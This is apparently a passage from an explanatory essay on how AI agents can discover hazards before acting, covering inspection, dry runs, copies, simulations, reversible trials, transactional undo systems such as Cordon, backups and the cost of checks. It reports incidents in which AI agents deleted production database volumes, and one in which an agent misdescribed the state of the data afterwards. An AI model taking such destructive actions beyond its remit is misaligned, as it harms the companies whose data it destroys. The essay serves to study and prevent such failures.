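This agent does discover dangers by trial, but the boundary keeps each trial from being ruinous. If inputs keep coming from the same distribution, whatever it is, the agent's average shortfall per round approaches zero, although it gives up whatever it could have gained beyond the boundary. The proof also assumes that the agent knows L and how noisy the rewards are, and that abstaining never does harm. The model leaves out losses that can never be made up, such as losing the only copy of a company's records. Liaw and Plaut note that the agent in their model could make up for any loss over enough rounds.

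The algorithm is cautious only outside the boundary. Inside it, the algorithm acts unless it already has evidence of harm. If it measures familiarity by a directory's name, the payroll `tmp` falls near the centre, and the agent deletes it at the first opportunity. The supposed limit on the loss is then wrong too, because the reward drops sharply between two directories that the agent treats as similar.

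The algorithm might not even learn from the accident. Suppose all the directories in one box look alike, and one in 2,000 is ruinous to delete. If a harmless deletion gains 1 and a ruinous one loses 1,000, the average reward is 0.9995 − 0.5, or about 0.5. Abstaining earns zero, so the algorithm keeps deleting and destroys something important about once in every 2,000 deletions. Opening a few files first would avoid those losses, but in Liaw and Plaut's model the agent can only commit or abstain.

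## Learning about a danger without suffering it

Real agents can usually do more than commit to an action or abstain from it. An agent that wants to delete a directory can first read the documentation, ask an employee, look inside, preview the command or try it on a copy. It can also make the real attempt small or reversible. These alternatives to a harmful trial suit different hazards, and all of them can fail.

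### Reading and asking

Current documentation helps with outdated beliefs and mistakes about commands but not with local facts, and it is sometimes wrong. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres*, a guide for users of the PostgreSQL database, warns that restoring a backup removes any newer ones. But according to Railway's reference page on the same feature, the newer backups survive on the old volume. If the guide is right, an agent that read only the reference page could destroy the newer backups by accident.

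Reports of other people's accidents help with any hazard that somebody has already met, even one that was unprecedented at the time. After reading about the PocketOS deletion on X, a Railway customer, document8n, asked on the support forum how to protect a production database (*What are best practices for backing up the production data?*). The customer learned from the reply that wiping a volume also deletes its backups, without losing anything. However, the story had already changed in the retelling, because the customer had heard that the agent used Railway's command-line program, whereas Crane describes a direct request to the API. Such reports also go out of date. By 1 May, Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) had announced the 48-hour delay for API deletions, so anyone relying on Crane's account would have had the wrong rule within a week.

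People who know the system are the best source for local facts that nobody has written down. But an agent can pass its own mistake on to them through the wording of its question. If the PocketOS agent had asked Crane, "May I delete the broken staging volume?", he might well have agreed, because the question assumes that the volume belongs only to staging. "Does production use the volume with this ID?" would have given him a specific fact to check. He could still have been wrong, as he was about his own token, and there may be nobody who knows about an unprecedented hazard.

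### Looking around first

Read-only inspection is the main way to discover an environment-specific hazard. Lin and Milani Fard (2025), in *A Context-Aware LLM-Based Action Safety Evaluator for Automation Agents*, built a safety checker around it, called LLM-SafetyEval. It works in four steps:

1. It takes the read-only actions at the start of the agent's plan and runs them on the real computer.
2. A language model simulates the remaining actions, using what the real ones returned.
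3. A model writes a description of the risks.
4. A model rates the danger from that description and the record of the run.

The first step addresses a weakness of ToolEmu, which simulates everything. If an agent in ToolEmu is asked to stop the five programs using the most processor time, it gets a list of invented programs, so checking that run reveals little about the real machine.

The published experiment doesn't test this idea. GPT-3.5 judged 162 recorded agent runs, and its accuracy was 54.9% with no description of the risks, 69.1% with descriptions it had written itself, 73.5% with descriptions by GPT-4, and 75.3% with the benchmark's own. This suggests that describing the risks helps, but the part of the program that wrote the descriptions could not yet take in anything from the real computer. Lin and Milani Fard claim in the abstract that such information improved the descriptions,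 but they leave the comparison that would show this to future work.

The design also uses a language model to decide which actions are read-only. When the tool's description doesn't help, the model relies on its general knowledge. A model that assumed Prisma's `migrate diff` was a harmless comparison would class it as read-only and run it on the live system.

Some inspections cause damage, so more diagnosis is not necessarily safer, as Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *InfraBench*. They gave 18 combinations of agent program and model 12 tasks in repairing servers and databases, with three attempts at each. One task involved a damaged SQLite database. SQLite can keep recent changes in a separate file, the write-ahead log, and merge them into the main file later. Opening the database can trigger this merge and discard evidence needed for the repair, so the agent should copy the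 log first. With 13 of the 18 combinations, the agent opened the database before copying the log in at least one attempt.

An agent can also stop looking too soon. With 15 of the 18 combinations, the agent left a hidden setting in place at least once, sometimes after the system had begun to report a healthy status.

### Previews, copies and simulations

A dry run shows what a command would do without executing it. This can correct a mistake about the command's effect or expose a local hazard by listing the actual targets. For example, Terraform can list everything a destroy command would remove, and that list would have included the database of Grigorev's course platform.

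But "dry run" has no fixed meaning, even within one company. In AWS's *DeleteVolume*, which covers deleting a disk on Amazon's cloud service, a dry run checks only whether the user has permission. A similar check would have approved the PocketOS deletion, because the token had permission. The dry run for AWS's network firewall, described in *dryRun*, returns whatever the real request would return. Dry runs can also have effects of their own. AWS bills dry runs of its encryption-key service like real requests and counts them towards the customer's usage limit, so too many of them can delay real work.

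Terraform's previews can include changes that never happen, according to *Inaccurate modifications in the Terraform plan*, by Terraform's maker, HashiCorp. This errs on the safe side, although people who see many false alarms may stop reading the list. It is worse if the preview itself changes something, which can happen because Terraform sometimes runs a user's script to collect information for the preview. *Terraform data external resource bash script executing while run terraform plan* is a user's question about how to prevent the script from running.

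A copy of the system lets the agent run the real command and see what it does. This works for outdated beliefs, mistakes about a command and even unprecedented hazards, because the harm can occur in the copy without anyone having predicted it. For example, Railway can restore a database to an earlier moment as a new service beside the original, which keeps running unchanged. Copies fail when they are less separate from the real system than they look, like the test copy with the junctions. They may also lack the customers, schedules and connected services through which the harm would occur.

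Simulating an environment takes fewer resources than copying it, but reveals less. *Gecko* (2026) lets an agent try its plan on simulated tools before using the real ones. A language model writes each simulated reply from the proposed request, the tool's description and a record of what has happened so far. In an example from the survey *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), an agent about to click "Purchase" first has another program predict the resulting page, and changes its plan if the predicted page shows an unintended charge.

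Simulating an action before taking it should help an agent that knows about a danger but hasn't thought of it. It can't supply a local fact that the agent lacks. If PocketOS's agent had described the volume to a simulator as part of staging, the simulator would probably have returned a successful deletion with no effect on production.

### Trials that the agent can undo

In classical planning, a branch of AI that works with explicit lists of states and actions, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the original state (*POLAR*, 2026). A reversible trial can limit the harm from all four kinds of hazard that pretraining doesn't cover, because the agent doesn't have to know in advance what will go wrong. The agent does have to notice the harm in time and know how to restore the original state.

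The agent also has to test the same action it will later rely on. Before Railway's change, an agent could have deleted a test volume through the website, restored it, and wrongly concluded that it could undo an API deletion too.

Trying an action on a small part of its target first limits the damage, but that part may not contain the hazard. If one file in 1,000 is important, a trial on ten random files will miss every important file about 99% of the time. Some actions can't be divided, such as a single request that deletes a whole volume.

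Researchers have begun to build undo functions into the software around agents. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) calls undo "the rarest capability" and distinguishes three kinds: correcting the agent's own stored memory, unwinding a half-finished task, and reversing an effect on the outside world, such as a payment. The last is the rarest and matters most. Two common agent tests, AppWorld and τ-bench, score whether an action was right but not whether the agent could undo a wrong one.

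*POLAR* describes two designs for undoing an agent's actions. SagaLLM writes a compensating action for each step when it plans the task, and runs these in reverse order if something fails. STRATUS records the steps as they happen and has a separate agent undo them. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's prompt along with the environment, but keeps a memory of the failed attempt. Without that memory, the agent would restart with the same beliefs and could repeat its mistake.

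Other designs borrow from databases the idea of a transaction, a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. In *Agentic Transaction* (2026), an agent's changes become final only if the result meets the conditions of the task. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) puts the agent's file changes in a hidden copy and holds outgoing actions, such as messages, in a queue. A program then checks them together and either releases them all or discards them all. In one test, a clean-up command stayed inside its permitted folder but would have deleted more files than the rules allowed, so Cordon discarded the deletions.

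Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 tasks that each led to a forbidden effect. Without protection, all 45 effects occurred. Rules modelled on existing defences stopped 14 of them in time, and Cordon stopped all 45. The perfect score is less impressive because Chen and colleagues built both the tasks and Cordon, and Cordon can stop only what its rules forbid. For example, a limit on the number of deletions helps against an unforeseen hazard that deletes many files, but not against one that deletes a single important volume.

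The undo results are more useful. After a failed step, Cordon restored the files in about 4 milliseconds, and the agent could continue properly in all 15 trials. Git's ordinary restore command typically left 73 differences and worked in none of the trials. A more thorough git clean-up worked in 12, but it didn't restore file permissions. An agent therefore can't rely on git to undo everything it does in a folder.

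Cordon covers only tools that pass through it, and it can delay a message but not take it back. To save time, the prototype also leaves `.git` folders out of its snapshots, though a developer might need the history in them for a recovery. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) points out that engineers know how to undo changes in a single file system or database, but that an agent's task may touch several systems, which would all have to return to the same point.

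### Deleting an unfamiliar volume

Suppose an agent has to reduce a company's storage bill on a hosting platform it has never used. It finds a 40-gigabyte volume called `reports-old`, which belongs to a database that nobody has used for 60 days. The platform has the rules that Railway had in April 2026. A sensible agent would start with the checks that change nothing, since any of them could end the matter:

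1. **Documentation.** The agent learns that an API deletion takes effect at once and applies in every environment. It also learns that wiping a volume destroys its backups, so it decides not to count on those.
2. **Inspection.** It looks up which environments use the volume, and finds only staging. The database tables contain invoices, which don't fit the idea of disposable test data.
3. **A question.** It asks the finance department who uses these invoices and when. An accountant replies that she used to run a report from them every quarter, but thinks the report has moved to a new database.
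4. **A dry run.** If the platform offers only a permission check, the agent learns that its token can delete the volume, which says nothing about whether it should.
5. **A backup and a test of it.** The agent exports the database to another provider, restores the export into an empty database, and compares the contents. This shows whether the export works, how long a recovery takes and how old the data would be.
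6. **A reversible trial.** It disconnects the volume without deleting it, and waits until the next quarterly report has run. If the report fails, reconnecting the volume repairs it.
7. **The deletion.** It deletes the volume and confirms that the export is still there.

Inspection alone would not have revealed that the quarterly report needs the database, because nothing had used the database for 60 days. The six checks might still not reveal that an auditor needs the invoices once a year. The agent will have deleted the volume by the time the auditor asks for them, but the company can restore the export.

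A platform can enforce part of this sequence. In May 2026, a customer reported that Railway's own agent had wiped a production volume while investigating a crash, and then told the customer to restore a backup if there was one. The automated reply in danniel-porto (2026), *The railway agent WIPED my production database volume!*, says that both changes were marked "Discarded" and had never taken effect. Railway's agent has to leave such changes for the user to review. If the reply is right, the data survived, although the customer believed it was gone and the agent had responded as if it were.

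### Safeguards that rest on beliefs

Each check in the example depends on another of the agent's beliefs. The export protects the data only if it is complete and separate from the volume. If the comparison is unreliable, the restored copy does not show that the export is complete. These beliefs also come partly from pretraining and can be false in the same way as the belief that made the deletion look safe.

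Railway's guide recommends regular exports to separate storage as protection against "anything happening to the project", but its instructions place that storage in the same project. A customer would need to find out whether the storage survives when somebody deletes the project, and a token with access to the whole account could presumably reach both the database and the exports. The guide also suggests comparing row counts, but the PostgreSQL statistics it uses contain only estimates. The practice restore takes place on the production server and ends with a command to delete the scratch database, so an agent that confused the names of the scratch and production databases could delete the production data.

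Adding checks helps less if they rely on the same assumption. If three checks each miss a hazard one time in ten, and they fail independently, all three miss it one time in 1,000. But if all three rely on the assumption that the volume belongs only to staging, they could all miss it one time in ten.

Software can sometimes require a guarantee that a dry run will change nothing, but a person has to give that guarantee. Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many servers, lets companies add their own programs to check or change each request. It accepts a dry run only if all of these programs have been declared free of side effects during dry runs, according to Kubernetes' *apiserver dry run and kubectl diff* (2019). Otherwise it rejects the request, according to the design document Kubernetes' *KEP-576*. Refusing without a guarantee is the right default, but if a programmer's declaration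 is wrong, the dry run will still change something. The designers had to check their own built-in programs for the same fault.

The chain can end at a safeguard that works regardless of what the agent believes. The clearest case is a backup in a separate account that the agent's credentials can't reach. Google Cloud, for example, lets users prevent its separate backups from being deleted. If such a backup runs daily, an agent that is wrong about everything on the platform can destroy at most about a day's changes.

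The company's staff still have to be right that the agent can't reach the backup, but they can test this safely. They create a dummy backup, try to delete it with the agent's credentials, and confirm that the attempt fails. They also restore a real backup from time to time, since one that nobody has restored is, in Railway's word, "unverified". They can tolerate some uncertainty as long as the company could bear the remaining loss. A backup can't undo some actions, such as sending an email or publishing a password. For those, the equivalent safeguard is to withhold the agent's permission to send or publish.

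### What the checks cost

Suppose the steps in the example need half an hour of employees' time at $80 an hour and $2 of model use. Storing the export for three months at Railway's price of $0.015 per gigabyte per month adds $1.80, for a total of $43.80. If losing the invoices would cost $100,000, the steps are worthwhile when they lower the chance of that loss by more than 0.0438 percentage points, or about 1 in 2,300. If the volume held test data that someone could recreate for $50, the steps would have to lower the chance of losing it by about 88 percentage points, so a quick look would be enough.

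If deleting the volume saves $6 a month, the company needs more than seven months to recover the cost of the checks, so the agent might do better to leave this volume alone and look for a larger one.

Spending more on an agent doesn't necessarily make it more reliable. In Gao and colleagues' experiment, the most expensive combination, which used Gemini 3.5 Flash, cost about $194 for all its attempts and earned at least half the marks in 67% of them. Grok 4.5 cost about $15 and earned at least half the marks in 86% of its attempts. Some of the most expensive runs were long series of unsuccessful steps, including one of 1,630 steps.

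The burden of interruptions is harder to estimate. When the policy was to approve every risky action, Cordon requested approval once per task on average, and tasks took 23% longer (31 seconds instead of 26). All of these tasks were risky, and preset policies decided the approvals, so the figure doesn't show how long a busy employee would take to reply. The number of interruptions depends heavily on the model, judging by the quitting rates Bonagiri and colleagues measured.

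Safeguards that the company sets up once are usually the better choice, because they protect every later task without interrupting anyone. If a separate backup takes two days to arrange and the agent makes 5,000 changes a year, that is about 12 seconds of work per change in the first year, assuming eight-hour days. The slower checks then make sense mainly for actions that the backup can't reverse, and for those where losing even a day's work would be serious. But backups and delayed deletions also preserve data that the company may have to erase by law or because it promised a customer.
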